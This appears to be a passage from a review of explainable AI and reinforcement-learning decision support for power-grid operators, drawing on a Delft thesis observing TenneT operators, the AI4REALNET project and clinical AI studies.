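For a Delft master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. The GridOptions tool was still at an early stage, and operators compared its options with their own judgement. Each operator had six screens, and they all shared a display wall. They constantly checked sources against one another, including market prices and a public rain forecast.

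During the visit, the load on one line rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no problem. When it reached 120%, the senior operator tested two ways of rerouting the current, but neither was enough. He then isolated part of the grid, which removed the overload but left the grid less able to survive a component failure. For a lasting solution, he arranged for two power producers to reduce their output. He found only afterwards that the cause was a plant producing 70 megawatts after declaring it would produce nothing.

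GridOptions does not feature in Koster's account of this event, and it would have had the same problem as the forecast. Its plans depend on predicted production, so an undeclared 70 megawatts can make a good plan useless. Attribution bars for a learned agent would not necessarily have helped either, because they could show that the agent relied on the plant's declared output, but not that the declaration was false. The operator needed a warning that the forecast and the live measurements disagreed, but Koster found that the operator had to work this out from several systems.

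The observations also suggest that explanations are more useful in calmer periods, when operators looked for causes and explored other options. During an overload, they sometimes watched only the bars showing the load on each line, and information about longer-term issues got in their way. Koster saw only two half-shifts and spoke directly with four of the operators, which is too little evidence to establish how common these habits are. The thesis does, however, record behaviour under real responsibility, which no simulation can fully reproduce.

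Operators can also explain their decisions to developers. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would use proposed grid configurations and, if not, why. The team then turned the objections into rules for the optimiser. These rules can remove unacceptable proposals before operators see them, whereas with an explanation operators still have to reject them one by one.

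### The missing field record

AI4REALNET, the European project on AI for networks, comes closest to bringing reinforcement-learning agents with explanations into control rooms. AI4REALNET (2026) lists several such agents behind its interface, including one designed for safe learning and one that learns together with its user. They run on Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator. The project also funded the GridOptions evaluation, which involved operators in their own control room but did not use a reinforcement-learning agent. The project runs until 31 March 2027, according to AIoDP, so results from operators may still follow.

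Apparently no one has published a field record of professionals using feature attributions from a deployed reinforcement-learning agent. Sivaraman and colleagues studied real clinicians and a real agent, but the patients were past cases and the attributions explained only how the patients were grouped. In the first hospital test of the AI Clinician, the doctors on duty did not see its recommendations. The planned bedside study could provide the first such record if the researchers log what the agent recommended, which explanation was on screen, whether the doctor looked at it before prescribing, and which parts of the advice she followed or postponed.
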